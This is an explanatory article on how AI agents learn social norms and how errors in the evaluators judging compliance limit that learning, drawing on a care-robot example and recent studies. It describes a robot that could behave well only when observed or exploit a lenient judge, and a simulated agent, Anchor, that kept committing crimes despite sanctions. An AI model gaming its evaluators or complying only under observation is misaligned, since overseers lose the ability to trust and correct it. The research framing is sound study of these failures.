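# How norm learning depends on the evaluators that judge compliance

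## What is norm learning, and who or what judges compliance?

Norm learning means working out which behaviour a community permits and which it forbids by watching what its members do and how they respond to one another. Researchers study it mainly in artificial agents, such as programs in simulated societies, language models and robots. *Norm Identification through Plan Recognition* (2020) notes that some researchers call it norm identification, norm recognition or norm detection. A new agent is not given the rules, so it depends on others' reactions and judgements, and errors or gaps in those can end up in what it learns.

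A hypothetical care robot starts work in a small residential home, where it brings the tea, fetches things and reminds people about their medicine. The home's customs have never been written down, but everyone who lives there knows them. Tea goes first to whoever has lived there longest. Anyone who wants to enter a bedroom knocks and waits for an answer. Nobody crosses in front of the television during the afternoon quiz. On its first day, the robot pushes its trolley past the screen during the quiz, and a resident clicks her tongue at it. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well AI agents pick up unfamiliar norms, starts from a very similar scene in a care home's common room.

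Each of these house rules is a *norm*, a community's shared standard for which behaviour is permitted. The robot is the *learner*. The resident has reached a *verdict*, a judgement that behaviour complies with the norm or violates it. She has expressed it through a *sanction*, a penalty or sign of disapproval that someone imposes on an agent for behaviour they judge to be a violation. Sanctions can be mild. *Building AI for the Democratic Matrix* (Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell, 2026), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, counts mockery, criticism and exclusion as sanctions, alongside physical injury and material loss.

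The same essay separates judging from punishing. A classification scheme C labels every action in every situation as permissible or impermissible, and a sanctioning scheme σ describes how members respond when they see a violation. The robot observes only these responses and has to infer C from them. If a resident disapproves but is too polite to show it, the robot does not observe her judgment.

A sanction gives the learner both evidence that a norm exists and a motive to comply with it, as Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan point out in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024). Li and colleagues express the motive in a formula for the learner's reward at each step, R = R_task − λω, where R_task is the reward from the learner's own task, ω is 1 if the community sanctions the move and 0 if it does not, and λ is the size of the penalty.

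### Why not give the robot a list?

Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Room*, give several reasons why a list of norms would be of little use: norms cover almost everything people do, they differ from group to group, they can shift quickly, and many are arbitrary. The order of the tea is arbitrary, since nobody would come to harm if the newest resident drank first. But the others would mind, and the robot could not have inferred this from any general principle about welfare or politeness. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) also lists context dependence, arbitrariness and dynamism among the basic facts that an account of appropriate behaviour has to explain.

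A robot can infer little about a particular household's rules from general knowledge, as one experiment illustrates. *LUDIUS* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests AI models that control a robot in simulated households, and one part of it follows a family celebrating Seollal, the Korean Lunar New Year. For 11 episodes, the researchers reversed the family's rules, so that, for instance, the robot had to serve children before elders. Seven models together passed 57 times under the original rules, and 56 of those passes held up under the reversed ones. The models could therefore follow either rule when told which one the household had, but nobody has told the care robot which rule applies.

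Written rules from the manager would help with the tea and the television, but the Knight First Amendment Institute essay argues that such instructions are always incomplete, because nobody can foresee every situation and general rules leave gaps when applied. For example, a rule that the robot must wait for an answer before entering a bedroom may not settle whether it should still wait if it hears a thud behind the door.

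According to *Norm Identification through Plan Recognition*, learning from sanctions works well where members regularly break norms and others openly sanction them, and badly where nearly everyone complies. In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) gave their simulated agents access to every sanction in the society, along with a built-in module that sorts observed behaviour into approved and disapproved. But as Wynn and colleagues note, human sanctions often take the form of silence, avoidance or withdrawn cooperation, and carry little information about which rule the offender broke. A household robot serving tea, for example, might interpret a click of the tongue as a complaint about a squeaking trolley or about late tea.

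### Who gives the verdicts

An *evaluator* is any person, group or system whose verdicts on compliance reach the learner or its trainers. The home has three kinds.

The residents are *social observers*, members of the community who see others' behaviour and may sanction or report it. An artificial agent can also be a social observer. A resident sees what happens in the room while she is there and paying attention. She judges it on the spot and shows the robot her verdict directly, with a frown, a remark or a hand on the trolley, which the robot must interpret.

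In *Signal or 'Noise'* (2026), Stiber, Khan and colleagues studied such reactions outside the laboratory by running a coffee-making robot in a university hallway for about three weeks. Participants visibly reacted to 42 of the 43 errors they witnessed, but these reactions were harder to distinguish from ordinary behavior. People smiled at 60% of the errors, but they also smiled when no error was occurring in 62% of interactions. Grimaces and attempts to help the robot by hand were clearer signs of an error, since the researchers recorded them only in response to errors. On average, the reaction began 18.8 seconds after a person could first have noticed the problem, and by then a robot may be doing something else. These errors were mostly malfunctions, such as failing to grab a capsule. Violations of social norms may be easier to overlook. *Why Robots Are Bad at Detecting Their Mistakes* (2025)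 mentions an earlier study in which some users did not perceive a robot's deliberate norm violations as violations.

The company that supplies the robot has its own evaluator, a *classifier*, which is a trained model that labels behaviour as compliant or violating. Here it is a language model acting as a judge. Its input is the robot's log, which contains the commands, the spoken words and whatever the sensors stored. It can judge every episode as soon as the episode ends, and the company uses its verdicts to train the robot, as scores or labelled examples. Kim and colleagues use a similar judge, but to test models rather than train them. In one of their episodes, a man asks the robot to keep a wedding slideshow secret from his fiancée. When she asks about it, the judge fails any reply that reveals the slideshow, hints at it or lies. Ordinary program code checks simpler matters, like where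 the objects ended up. The judge cannot take into account what a resident felt but did not show, because the log has no record of it.

On Friday the manager goes through the week's incident sheets, complaints and robot logs. This is *post-hoc identification*, which means finding violations after the event from records or outcomes. She can notice things that no resident could have seen in the moment, such as a medicine reminder that went to the wrong room three days running. But her verdict affects the robot only later and indirectly, when technicians change its instructions or retrain it. In *Robot Accident Investigation*, Winfield, Winkle and colleagues (2020) work through a similar fictional case. A neighbour finds an elderly woman collapsed on the floor while her assisted-living robot wanders about, having apparently failed to call for help. They want investigators to treat such accidents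 as rigorously as air accidents and to establish what happened, why, and what to change. Air accident investigators use flight recorder data as well as interviews with witnesses.

All of this depends on what somebody recorded. *Nursing Homes Failed To Report 43 Percent of Falls With Major Injury* (2025), a report by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), found that homes left 43 percent of serious falls leading to hospitalization out of their assessments of residents on Medicare, the federal insurance program mainly for older people. The homes supply these data themselves, and falls can lower their public quality scores, so they may have a reason not to report them. A fall is not a norm violation, but a manager who relied on records this incomplete would have little chance of judging what the robot did just before many of the falls.

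### Two ways to get a verdict wrong

An evaluator can let a violation pass or object to something the norm allows. Suppose that in its first week the robot does 200 things that the home's norms cover, and 20 of them are violations. The counts below are invented.

| | Evaluator's verdict: violation | Evaluator's verdict: compliant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Really a violation | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Really compliant | 18 | 162 | 180 |

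The *missed-violation rate*, m, is the share of real violations that the evaluator judges compliant, here 5 out of 20, or 25%. The *false-accusation rate*, f, is the share of compliant acts that the evaluator judges violations, here 18 out of 180, or 10%. Youden's index, J = 1 − m − f, combines the two rates and is 0.65 in this example. Even though f is only 10%, 18 of the evaluator's 33 accusations are false, because compliant acts are much more common than violations.

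Some participants mistook three of the coffee robot's correct actions for errors. It gripped its cups tightly to avoid dropping them, took two at a time so that the hot drink would not burn anyone's fingers, and tugged hard at the capsule dispenser. Errors can also arise when a robot interprets people's reactions. *Robot Error Awareness Through Human Reactions* (2025) warns that these reactions are ambiguous without context and can produce false positives. If a resident groans at a wrong answer on the quiz and the robot takes the groan as meant for itself, it will learn as if she had judged its behavior to be wrong.

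If the evaluator misses a violation, the robot has some reason to think it is allowed to enter bedrooms unannounced. A false accusation may instead lead it to stop offering tea to someone who wanted it.

### Consistent, correct, and on whose behalf

An evaluator's errors can be random, meaning equally likely whatever the details of the act, or systematic, meaning they recur on a recognisable kind of act. An error rate alone does not distinguish the two. In *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) borrow two terms from measurement theory, the part of social science concerned with measuring abstract concepts. *Reliability* is how consistent verdicts are when the same evaluator repeats them or when different evaluators give them. *Validity* is how well verdicts track the norm they are meant to apply. Random error harms reliability, and systematic error harms validity.

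Suppose the home's norm is to knock and then wait, but the company's judge passes every bedroom entry in which the robot knocked. If the robot knocks and enters without waiting, the judge will give the same wrong verdict however many times it is run. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares an evaluator like this to a thermometer stuck on one reading. The paper reports tests of seven language-model judges on whether scientific claims overreach their evidence, a different subject from house rules but one that shows the same problem. The judges kept their verdict 94.5% of the time when an edit left the substance of a claim alone, but changed it only 31.9% of the time when an edit made the claim broader or stronger.

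Kim and colleagues checked their judge for both reliability and validity. When they re-scored 273 episodes, the judge reproduced every original outcome, which is evidence that it is reliable. On a sample of individual criteria, it agreed with the majority of three human annotators about 90% of the time, roughly as well as the annotators agreed with one another. This agreement is evidence of validity only to the extent that the annotators themselves judged correctly.

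A resident might object to the trolley when her hip hurts and let it pass when she has slept well. Over a month, her verdicts may average out close to the home's norm, but the robot can learn very little about the norm from her verdicts on any one afternoon. She is unreliable, but she has no consistent bias that the robot could learn.

The night staff like bedroom doors left ajar so that they can look in, and the residents like them shut. The manager, reading the logs, marks each closed door as a violation. Her verdicts are consistent, and correct by the staff's standard, but they lack *representativeness*, a match with the verdicts of the community whose norm the robot is supposed to learn. Such clashes are common. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay observes that people belong to households, workplaces, religious groups and many other bodies at once, and that each can have its own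 scheme for what is acceptable.

### The norm in force, the norm applied and the norm acquired

The bedroom door example involves three norms that are easy to confuse. The *norm in force* is the one the residents share, which is to keep doors shut. The *norm applied* is the one the evaluator judges by, and the manager judges by the opposite norm. The *norm acquired* is the one the robot ends up acting on, which might be neither. For example, it could learn to leave doors open only on the nights before the manager reads the logs.

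A resident can be wrong about the norm in force, even if a norm is nothing more than a pattern of sanctioning. Vinitsky and colleagues describe social norms as collective patterns of sanctioning, and any single resident can depart from the group's pattern through inattention, bad temper or self-interest. One can also check her judgment by asking members whether they consider an act allowed. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay borrows Adam Smith's distinction between avoiding blame and avoiding conduct that deserves it. In the essay's terms, an agent has normative competence if it can predict and avoid sanctions, and normative compliance if it keeps to the community's standard even when a violation would probably go unpunished. A robot that behaves well only under observation lacks normative compliance.

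*NormGym* closes the first gap by design, because a program sanctions a move exactly when the hidden norm forbids it. Both m and f are therefore zero, and the norm applied is the norm in force. Even so, the best model that Li and colleagues tested, Claude Opus 5, finished its task without a violation in only 55.3% of test episodes. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 44.0% of episodes when it had to infer the norm and in 90.7% when the researchers told it the norm. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol kept a wrong belief through 173 moves by other agents that contradicted it, and dropped the belief only after being penalized itself. Wynn and colleagues found a different failure, in which their models copied the personal habits of individual group members along with the rule that the group enforced.

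Both gaps occur together in real homes, and the robot's behavior alone is not enough to tell them apart. If the robot leaves a door open at night, it may have misread the manager, or it may have learned exactly what she taught.

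## Is the evaluator the limit on every way of learning norms?

The claim that evaluators limit every method of norm learning rests on the premise that a learner observes verdicts rather than the norm itself. If two different norms would lead to the same verdicts on everything the learner encounters, it cannot tell from its observations which one the community holds.

Suppose the norm at the care home is to serve tea by length of residence, and the residents happened to move in from oldest to youngest. A robot that serves by age gets the order right every afternoon, so nobody objects. It would learn nothing more from another month of serving the same residents. The mistake shows only when a 95-year-old moves in and the robot serves her first.

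### The argument, premise by premise

1. The learner's evidence about the norm consists of verdicts.
2. Two norms that produce the same verdicts on everything the learner meets give it the same evidence.
3. Therefore only the learner's prior assumptions can favour one of them over the other.

The second premise is hard to dispute, and probability theory gives it an exact form. Cranefield, Meneguzzi and colleagues, in *A Bayesian Approach to Norm Identification*, compare candidate norms by their odds. For norms A and B and observations D,

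O(A:B | D) = O(A:B) × p(D | A) / p(D | B).

The first term on the right is the odds before the learner saw anything. The fraction compares how likely the observations would be under each norm. If both norms make the observations equally likely, the fraction is 1 and the odds don't change, however much data the learner sees.

In an example from the same paper, a traveller at point *a* wants to reach *d* and can go through either *b* or *c*. A norm that forbids going from *a* to *b* has the same effect as one that requires going from *a* to *c*, so a learner that picks the wrong norm still behaves correctly as long as the map stays the same. In the tea example, picking the wrong norm is harmless only until the newcomer arrives.

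In the tea example, the evaluators are faultless. The tie comes from the circumstances, and a new resident would break it. But in the bedroom door example, the company's judge accepts a knock whether or not the robot waits, so nothing the robot tries will reveal that it has to wait. If the robot assumes the judge is accurate, it will become increasingly confident that knocking is enough, because an accurate judge of the real norm would have objected by now. The learner can't distinguish an evaluator with a systematic error from an accurate evaluator of a different norm.

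The weak point is the first premise. Several methods learn norms without any sanctions, reports or labels, and they look like counterexamples.

### Copying people who already comply

Scheutz and Little, in *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning*, extract norms from demonstrations. ("Deontic" means concerned with obligation and permission.) Their learner watches other agents do a task and records the first action it sees in each state as obligatory there. If it later sees a different action in the same state, it reclassifies both as permitted. It treats everything it has not seen as forbidden. It then learns the task by trial and error, taking the obligatory action where there is one and otherwise choosing only among permitted actions.

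They tested this in a simulated supermarket. In one task, the agent had to find the shopping baskets on a grid of 437 squares. Of the 349 squares that were accessible and not already at the goal, the learner found a single "obligatory" move in 278. This left it so little to decide that it completed the task nearly every time from the start of training. An ordinary reinforcement learner, which learns from rewards alone, needed about 1,500 training episodes to do as well, and it broke norms along the way.

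All of this depends on the demonstrators behaving well. Scheutz and Little assume that the observed agents follow the same norms, and their procedure never deletes an action once the learner has recorded it. If one demonstrator walks out without paying, the learner permanently treats that action as permitted. If no other demonstrator has been in that state, the learner also treats it as obligatory.

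The demonstrators in the experiment were artificial agents that had learned to behave from an evaluator, so the evaluator's verdicts came in one stage earlier. The simulation contains twelve monitors, small programs that check each action for violations such as shoplifting, blocking the exit or taking more than one cart. In the basket task, the demonstrator lost 50 points for each violation during training. Something similar would happen with human demonstrators, because a manager who picks an experienced carer for the robot to watch has already judged that carer's conduct.

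Demonstrations also don't show whether an action is required. Scheutz and Little acknowledge that an "obligatory" action may simply be the best one. Most of the 278 obligations are presumably just sensible ways to walk to the baskets, and none of the twelve monitors requires a shopper to turn left at a particular shelf. If a shopper turned right and the evaluator didn't object, that verdict would show that turning left wasn't required.

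### Working backwards from what people avoid

*Norm Identification through Plan Recognition* tries to separate norms from convenience by considering what people could have done instead. The learner observes an agent, infers its goal, and uses a planner to generate other ways of reaching that goal. If travellers from Aberdeen to Paris could change planes in London but never do, the learner lists changing there as a possible prohibition, and removes it if it sees anyone do so. For obligations, the learner instead starts with every possible one and discards any that an observed plan omitted.

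The basic version of the method cannot handle violations, because a single breach of an obligation permanently removes that obligation. A second version counts the observations for and against each candidate norm and keeps the norms for which the ratio of the two counts passes a threshold. Both versions can wrongly infer a prohibition, for example if travellers avoid London only because the fares are higher.

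In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan replace the counting with probabilities. Their agents pick apples in a simulated world, where the apples regrow more slowly as a nearby river gets dirtier. Three experienced agents follow five norms, and a newcomer considers 68 candidate norms. For each candidate, the newcomer calculates how likely the others' actions would be if that norm were in force, and updates its belief in the norm. An agent that walks around a ripe apple on someone else's land is acting against its own interest, which is evidence for a norm against taking such apples.

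Nobody sanctioned anybody in this experiment, but the newcomer still learned most of the five norms within 300 steps. Earlier methods that learned from sanctions by trial and error needed millions. By the end, the newcomer had acquired 83% of the real norms on average, but only 32% of the norms it believed in were real.

One of the five norms required farmers to pay the agents who cleaned the river. To pay, a farmer had to run after its cleaner with the apples, which was often difficult. After 300 steps, the newcomer's confidence in the norm averaged only 0.4. It had often concluded that the norm didn't exist, when the norm was just hard to satisfy. From conduct alone, a farmer who tries to pay and fails looks much like one who owes nothing, but a single complaint from an unpaid cleaner would have shown the difference.

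The newcomer also made the opposite mistake. It came to believe that moving about was forbidden when more than 55% of the river was dirty. The others had never moved about under those conditions, but only because they cleaned the river before it got that dirty.

These methods replace the evaluator with an assumption that nearly everyone complies, which amounts to judging everything the learner sees as compliant. This is useless as an evaluator because it misses every violation and accuses nobody, so m = 1, f = 0 and J = 0. The information comes from what the community chooses to do and avoid, and it is good only while the base rate of violations is low.

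Cranefield and colleagues compared plan recognition with their own method, which uses both conduct and sanctions, on artificial norms about moving through a network. Even with a violation probability of 1%, plan recognition had inferred about 28 norms after five observations, and together they ruled out every compliant plan. After 20 observations, about 65% of the plans produced by the combined method were compliant. Sanctions made more difference when the researchers raised the violation probability to 30%, improving the share of compliant plans, although the learner also rejected more plans that were allowed. The researchers caution that they wrote the test norms in their own method's format, which may have put the other methods at a disadvantage.

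So the first premise is false as it stands, because a learner can get evidence from behaviour as well as from verdicts. A small change fixes this by widening the premise to include behaviour that somebody has vouched for, either by choosing the demonstrators or by assuming that most people comply. The argument then works, and whoever vouches for the behaviour can be wrong in the same ways as an evaluator.

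Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan also ran an experiment that escapes this limit because it had no evaluator. They put three learners together with no established norms. Each learner assumed that the others shared some set of norms, and over 300 steps they converged on a common set, many of them pointless. But because no norm was already in force, the learners had none to get wrong.

### Being told, and knowing already

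A more obvious objection is that somebody could just tell the robot the rules. The instruction "Serve whoever has lived here longest" would break the tie over the tea without a newcomer or a click of the tongue.

Learning norms from stated rules works well when the rules are true and complete. But stating a rule means judging a whole class of acts in advance, so whoever states it is in effect an evaluator. If the night staff write the house rules, the robot will learn that bedroom doors stay open. A mistake in a stated rule also recurs every time the rule applies. A later section discusses whether a learner should trust what others tell it about the norms.

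The other objection is that a modern language model already has some information about norms. It was trained on a great deal of text about how people behave, including in care homes, and may have learned that one waits for an answer after knocking. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan suggest using language models as a source of prior beliefs about which norms are likely.

The argument allows for this because its conclusion leaves room for prior assumptions. A good prior can also correct an evaluator. For example, a robot that expects people to want others to wait for an answer before entering might doubt an evaluator that never requires it. But much of what a model has read about manners consists of people approving and disapproving of one another, so pretraining gives it the judgments of earlier evaluators, most of whom don't know this particular home. Those judgments are a fair guide to widespread norms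 but a poor one to arbitrary local ones. A model might well guess that tea goes first to the oldest resident, or to the frailest, and be wrong about this home.

### When every verdict is correct

If evaluators were the only limit on norm learning, a learner with a perfect evaluator should do very well. NormGym, which Li and colleagues published in November 2026, tests this almost directly.

The model under test controls a newcomer who shares a grid with five to nine scripted agents. The grid is laid out like a café, bank or other public place, and a hidden norm applies to everyone on it. The 50 norms are deliberately arbitrary so that a model cannot recall them from training. Some restrict where agents may go (leave only by the left door) or when they may move (only on even-numbered turns). Others fix the shape of a queue or assign seats by the colour of an agent's shirt.

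The newcomer has 200 steps to learn. It sees every agent's position and actions, and a red X marks any agent that has just broken the norm. The marks are public, immediate and never wrong, and at least one of the scripted agents breaks the norm, so the newcomer has a marked violation to learn from. At each step the model writes down what it believes the norm to be. The researchers then freeze that belief and run new episodes in which the shortest route always breaks the norm. An episode counts as a joint success only if the newcomer completes both of its goals without breaking the norm.

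Claude Opus 5 had the best joint success rate in the test, 55.3% on the layout where it had learned, and this fell only to 51.3% on unfamiliar layouts. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 24.0% on the familiar layout, and none of the four smaller open models got above 3.3%. Claude Opus 5 scored 95.7% for completing its goals, so the task itself was not the obstacle. People can learn these norms, since taking the best human performance on each one gives 88.0%. That figure is a poor guide to how an average person would do.

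GPT-5.6 Sol did better on every family of norms when it was told the norm, though the gain varied by family. The table shows its results on the familiar layout.

| Norms about | Number of norms | Joint success when inferring the norm | Joint success when told the norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where agents may go | 12 | 69.4% | 100.0% |
| How and when they may move | 11 | 45.5% | 84.8% |
| Queueing | 16 | 20.8% | 91.7% |
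| Sharing seats, doors and space | 11 | 48.5% | 84.8% |
| All norms | 50 | 44.0% | 90.7% |

The model failed in 56% of episodes when it had to work out the norm. Telling it the norm cut the failure rate by 46.7 percentage points, to 9.3%, and the remaining failures reflect trouble carrying out a task under a known norm. The verdicts contained no errors, so they can't explain any of the failures. The contrast was clearest in queueing, where the model could stand in a zigzag queue when told to but could rarely work out from the red marks that the others wanted a zigzag.

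The researchers used a language model to track how closely the written beliefs matched the true norm (a later section covers how they checked its judgments). Beliefs improved most after the newcomer's own violations, less after it saw others sanctioned, and hardly at all after it watched others comply. The stronger models learned quickly over the first 50 steps and then mostly stopped, although they kept breaking the norm and being marked for it.

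In the run where GPT-5.6 Sol ignored 173 contrary moves, its inferred rule was that agents must not move within six squares of anyone from another group. Agents kept making such moves, and no red X appeared. With a perfect evaluator, the first of those moves was enough to refute the rule. Plan recognition and Bayesian rule induction learn almost entirely from compliant behaviour of this kind, but the language models barely used it. Most human participants said they had relied on watching others, or on both watching others and their own violations.

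Training helped a little. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, on 33 of the norms and tested it on the other 17. Its joint success rose from zero to 13.7% when they trained it both to choose compliant actions and to judge whether other agents' actions broke the norm. Training it only to judge actions left joint success at zero. Even the trained models hardly revised their beliefs after watching other agents. A larger model might gain more from the same training.

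It is also easier to learn norms in NormGym than in any real community. NormGym's norms never change, and its sanctions are never late, private or mistaken. The care robot would have to draw the same inferences from much worse evidence.

### Habits that look like rules

In *Reading the Room* (October 2026), Wynn and colleagues set up a different kind of community. Two AI agents discuss exam-style questions, and a newcomer, a small model called Gemma-3 4B, tries to join the discussion. The community has one of 48 invented norms, such as including a certain symbol in every message or writing "plok" instead of "therefore". If the newcomer's message follows the norm, the others share their answers and reasoning. Otherwise, they reply only "No response." The newcomer therefore has a reason to learn the norm, because seeing the others' reasoning makes its own answers more accurate.

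A memory of past discussions was not enough, so the researchers added what they call a normative module, a separate component that studies past exchanges and edits the newcomer's messages to fit the norm. This helped, but how much depended on the model used in the module and on the norm. With the largest model, Gemma 4 31B, messages followed the norm about 69% of the time on average, compared with around 35% for either of two other models. Inserting a symbol was easy, but using a word exactly twice was hard.

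Next, they gave the established agents personal habits that nobody enforced. In one case the norm was to include a lightning bolt. One module's written description of the norm correctly included the lightning bolt but also required a star, the word "side" and the made-up word "velmish". In general, the better a module followed the norm, the more of these habits it copied.

The dependence argument partly explains why the error persists. A cautious newcomer that always includes all four items gets its answers whether the norm requires one of them or all four, so it cannot tell which norm holds. It could find out from the evaluators' verdicts, either by leaving out the star once to see what happens or by noticing that the others have different habits and nobody shuts them out, but it does neither.

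The researchers then added a drawback to copying. They limited messages to 200 words and gave the established agents long-winded habits, such as opening with a sonnet. Young children copy fewer pointless actions when copying has a drawback, but the modules kept copying, ran out of space, and did worse on both the questions and the norm. With Gemma 4 31B, both scores fell by more than half.

NormGym offers some evidence that stronger models are less prone to this. Li and colleagues took eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had solved perfectly and gave all the scripted agents an unrelated habit. The model kept its perfect score on six of the eight and never mistook the habit for the norm. But these norms were already easy for the model, and the habit may be more confusing when the norm is hard to find.

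### Knowing the rule and breaking it anyway

A learner can also receive a correct verdict, understand it and carry on as before. *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) describes a simulated town of ten AI agents, all using the same Grok model. Agents could punch, intimidate or steal from one another, or set fire to buildings, and a victim or witness could report the crime. In five runs, a report succeeded only as often as the police in New South Wales take legal action over such crimes. In five others, reports were decided using a signed record of every action, and every report that matched a real crime led to a sanction.

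Over the ten runs, the agents committed 272 crimes and received 57 sanctions. One agent, Anchor, committed 233 of the crimes and received 54 of the sanctions. The median time between a sanction and the same agent's next crime was one hour of game time. After eight of the sanctions, the agent committed no further crime, but seven of those eight came in the last two hours of a run, when there was little time left to offend.

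Anchor broke the norm because of its goals and incentives, not because it had failed to learn the norm. Its profile instructed it to "manufacture productive conflict", and its reasoning treated being reported as more of that conflict. In terms of the reward formula R = R_task − λω, its task reward already favoured the violation, and Anchor did not count being reported as a penalty. Crime also brought a net gain in influence on average. By the researchers' rough estimate, an intimidation gained an agent 80 points of influence. Since victims and witnesses reported only about a third of crimes, the expected loss was about 69 points even when proof was certain.

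The other nine agents committed 28 crimes in the runs with uncertain proof and 11 in those with the signed record. This suggests that better verdicts did influence agents that hadn't been told to cause trouble. However, the agents in the signed-record runs also knew from their prompts that proof was certain, and that may have deterred them. The result for Anchor comes from one profile and one model. The researchers also helped design the record-keeping system they tested, though they registered their hypotheses in advance and reported every run.

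### A ceiling, and what lies below it

Evaluators limit every method in the sense that a learner relying on verdicts, or on behaviour that someone has vouched for, cannot be expected to get closer to the norm in force than that evidence allows. However good its learning method, the robot cannot learn "wait for an answer" from the judge's verdicts alone. Only prior knowledge can take it further, and only if the home's norm happens to match what the robot already expects.

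The claim is wrong if it means that evaluators are usually what holds learners back. In NormGym, the ceiling was already 100% and the best model reached 55.3%, so improving the evaluator would not have helped. Greater accuracy would not have changed Anchor's conduct either, because that was a matter of motive.

Extending Li and colleagues' comparison to a real robot makes it possible to measure the two kinds of loss separately. One copy of the robot learns from the residents' ordinary reactions. A second learns from the same episodes after someone has corrected the verdicts, and a third receives the house rules in writing. The difference between the first and second copies is the loss from the evaluators' errors. The difference between the second and third is the loss from having to infer the norm, and any violations by the third come from poor execution or lack of motive. If the first two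 copies behave alike, the company would do better to spend its money on improving the robot than on improving the evaluators.

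## How much error in the verdicts can a learner withstand?

A learner can withstand a lot of random error if the evaluator's verdicts are its only reward, and much less if breaking the norm also brings a reward. Systematic error has no comparable safe level, because a mistake that is rare when training starts can eventually ruin the training. Most of the evidence comes from experiments published in 2026 on language models that write code or do arithmetic.

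### How much of a penalty still deters

Suppose the care robot loses L units of reward each time the evaluator judges one of its acts a violation. If it breaks the norm, the evaluator notices with probability 1 − m, so a violation costs L(1 − m) on average. If it complies, the evaluator wrongly accuses it with probability f, so compliance costs Lf. Only the difference gives the robot a reason to comply:

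L(1 − m) − Lf = L(1 − m − f) = LJ.

Youden's index is therefore the fraction of the penalty that still deters. Youden proposed it in *Index for rating diagnostic tests* (1950) to compare medical tests that imperfectly separate sick people from healthy ones. Medical statisticians usually write it as sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, as Weisstein does in *Youden's J Statistic*. Sensitivity is 1 − m and specificity is 1 − f.

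Suppose the robot saves time by entering a bedroom without waiting for an answer, and the saved time adds g = 2 to its task reward. With L = 3 and a perfect evaluator, the robot would gain 2 and lose 3 by entering, so it waits. If the evaluator instead misses 30% of violations and wrongly accuses 10% of compliant acts, J falls to 0.6 and the deterrent to 1.8, which is less than 2. Entering then brings the robot 2 − 2.1 = −0.1 on average and waiting brings −0.3, so it does better by entering.

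The company could raise the penalty L until LJ > 2. With J = 0.6, L must exceed 2/0.6, or about 3.33. With J = 0.1, it must exceed 20. At J = 0 the evaluator penalises compliance as often as violation, so no penalty is large enough. If J is negative, a larger penalty makes matters worse, because the evaluator penalises compliance more often than violation.

Unreported violations also count as missed. In the simulated town in *Guardrails Between Agents*, about two thirds of crimes went unreported, so J was at most about one third, even when proof was certain. A penalty therefore had to be at least about three times the gain from a crime to deter it.

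Economists reached the same result for courts. Png proved in 1986 that wrongful acquittals and wrongful convictions weaken deterrence equally, just as m and f carry equal weight in J. Rizzolli and Stanca (2012), in *Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence*, argue that wrongful convictions weaken deterrence more for people who dislike risk or losses. In their two experiments, participants chose whether to steal from others under different probabilities of each error. Both errors weakened deterrence, and wrongful punishment weakened it more. An artificial learner that maximises its average reward has no such aversion to risk, so equal weighting is a better starting point for robots than for people.

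*Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence* cites an objection by Lando, who argued in 2006 that convicting people of someone else's crime doesn't weaken deterrence. If the manager blames the robot for a cup that a resident broke, the robot runs that risk whether or not it follows the rules, so the risk doesn't change the difference in expected penalty between following and breaking them. On this view, f should count only accusations about the compliant act itself, as when a resident mistakes the robot's waiting at her door for loitering. The paper also credits Kaplow and Shavell with the point that errors discourage people from taking part in useful activities. Even with a penalty large enough to deter violations, a robot that always waits still loses Lf per visit, and it could avoid that loss by not visiting.

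### When the verdicts are the only reward

J also governs reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a common way of training language models. A model answers questions, an automatic verifier such as a set of software tests marks each answer right or wrong, and training makes the kinds of answer marked right more likely. Researchers in this field use "false positive" to mean a wrong answer that the verifier accepts. If we treat a wrong answer as a violation, a false positive is a missed violation, so its rate is m, and f is the rate at which the verifier rejects right answers.

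Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, asked whether verifier errors only slow learning down or change where it ends up. They analysed GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a widely used training method. For each question the model writes a group of answers, the verifier gives each one a reward r of 1 or 0, and the method computes the answer's advantage over the rest of its group:

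A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / σ,

where σ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The update then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. A right answer earns its reward with probability 1 − f and a wrong one with probability m, so right answers lead by J/σ on average.

Let p be the share of bad answers among those the model gives to a question. In the simplest version of the theory, it changes at the rate

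dp/dt = −η (J/σ) p²(1 − p)²,

where η is the learning rate. Everything on the right except J is positive, so the sign of J decides the direction. If J is positive, the bad share shrinks towards zero. If J is zero, the share drifts, and if J is negative, bad answers multiply until they take over. Among positive values, a lower J only means slower progress, and the researchers reckon that J = 0.5 roughly doubles the number of training steps. The model must already give a right answer now and then, because at p = 1 the equation allows no change at all.

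Rad and colleagues then trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on 10,239 Python programming problems and flipped the verifier's verdicts at random. They ran each setting five times and tested the trained models on 594 other problems, using accurate verdicts. Before this training, the model solved about 12.8% of the test problems on its first attempt.

| J | m | f | Problems solved on the first attempt |
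|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.16% |

The change of direction at J = 0 is clear. The evidence that noise affects only speed is weaker, because the noisy runs were still behind when training stopped after 1,410 steps. Rad and colleagues don't claim to know where those runs would have finished.

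In the two settings with J = 0.3, missed errors did more harm than false accusations. The difference in σ may explain this. At the start, about 87% of the answers were wrong. A verifier that rejects most right answers then gives few rewards, and σ is about 0.19, while one that accepts 70% of wrong answers gives many, and σ is about 0.44. The lead J/σ is therefore more than twice as large with the first verifier. For a robot that breaks the norm in only 10% of its acts, the same calculation gives the opposite result, and false accusations would slow its learning more. Which kind of error is worse therefore depends partly on how well the learner already behaves.

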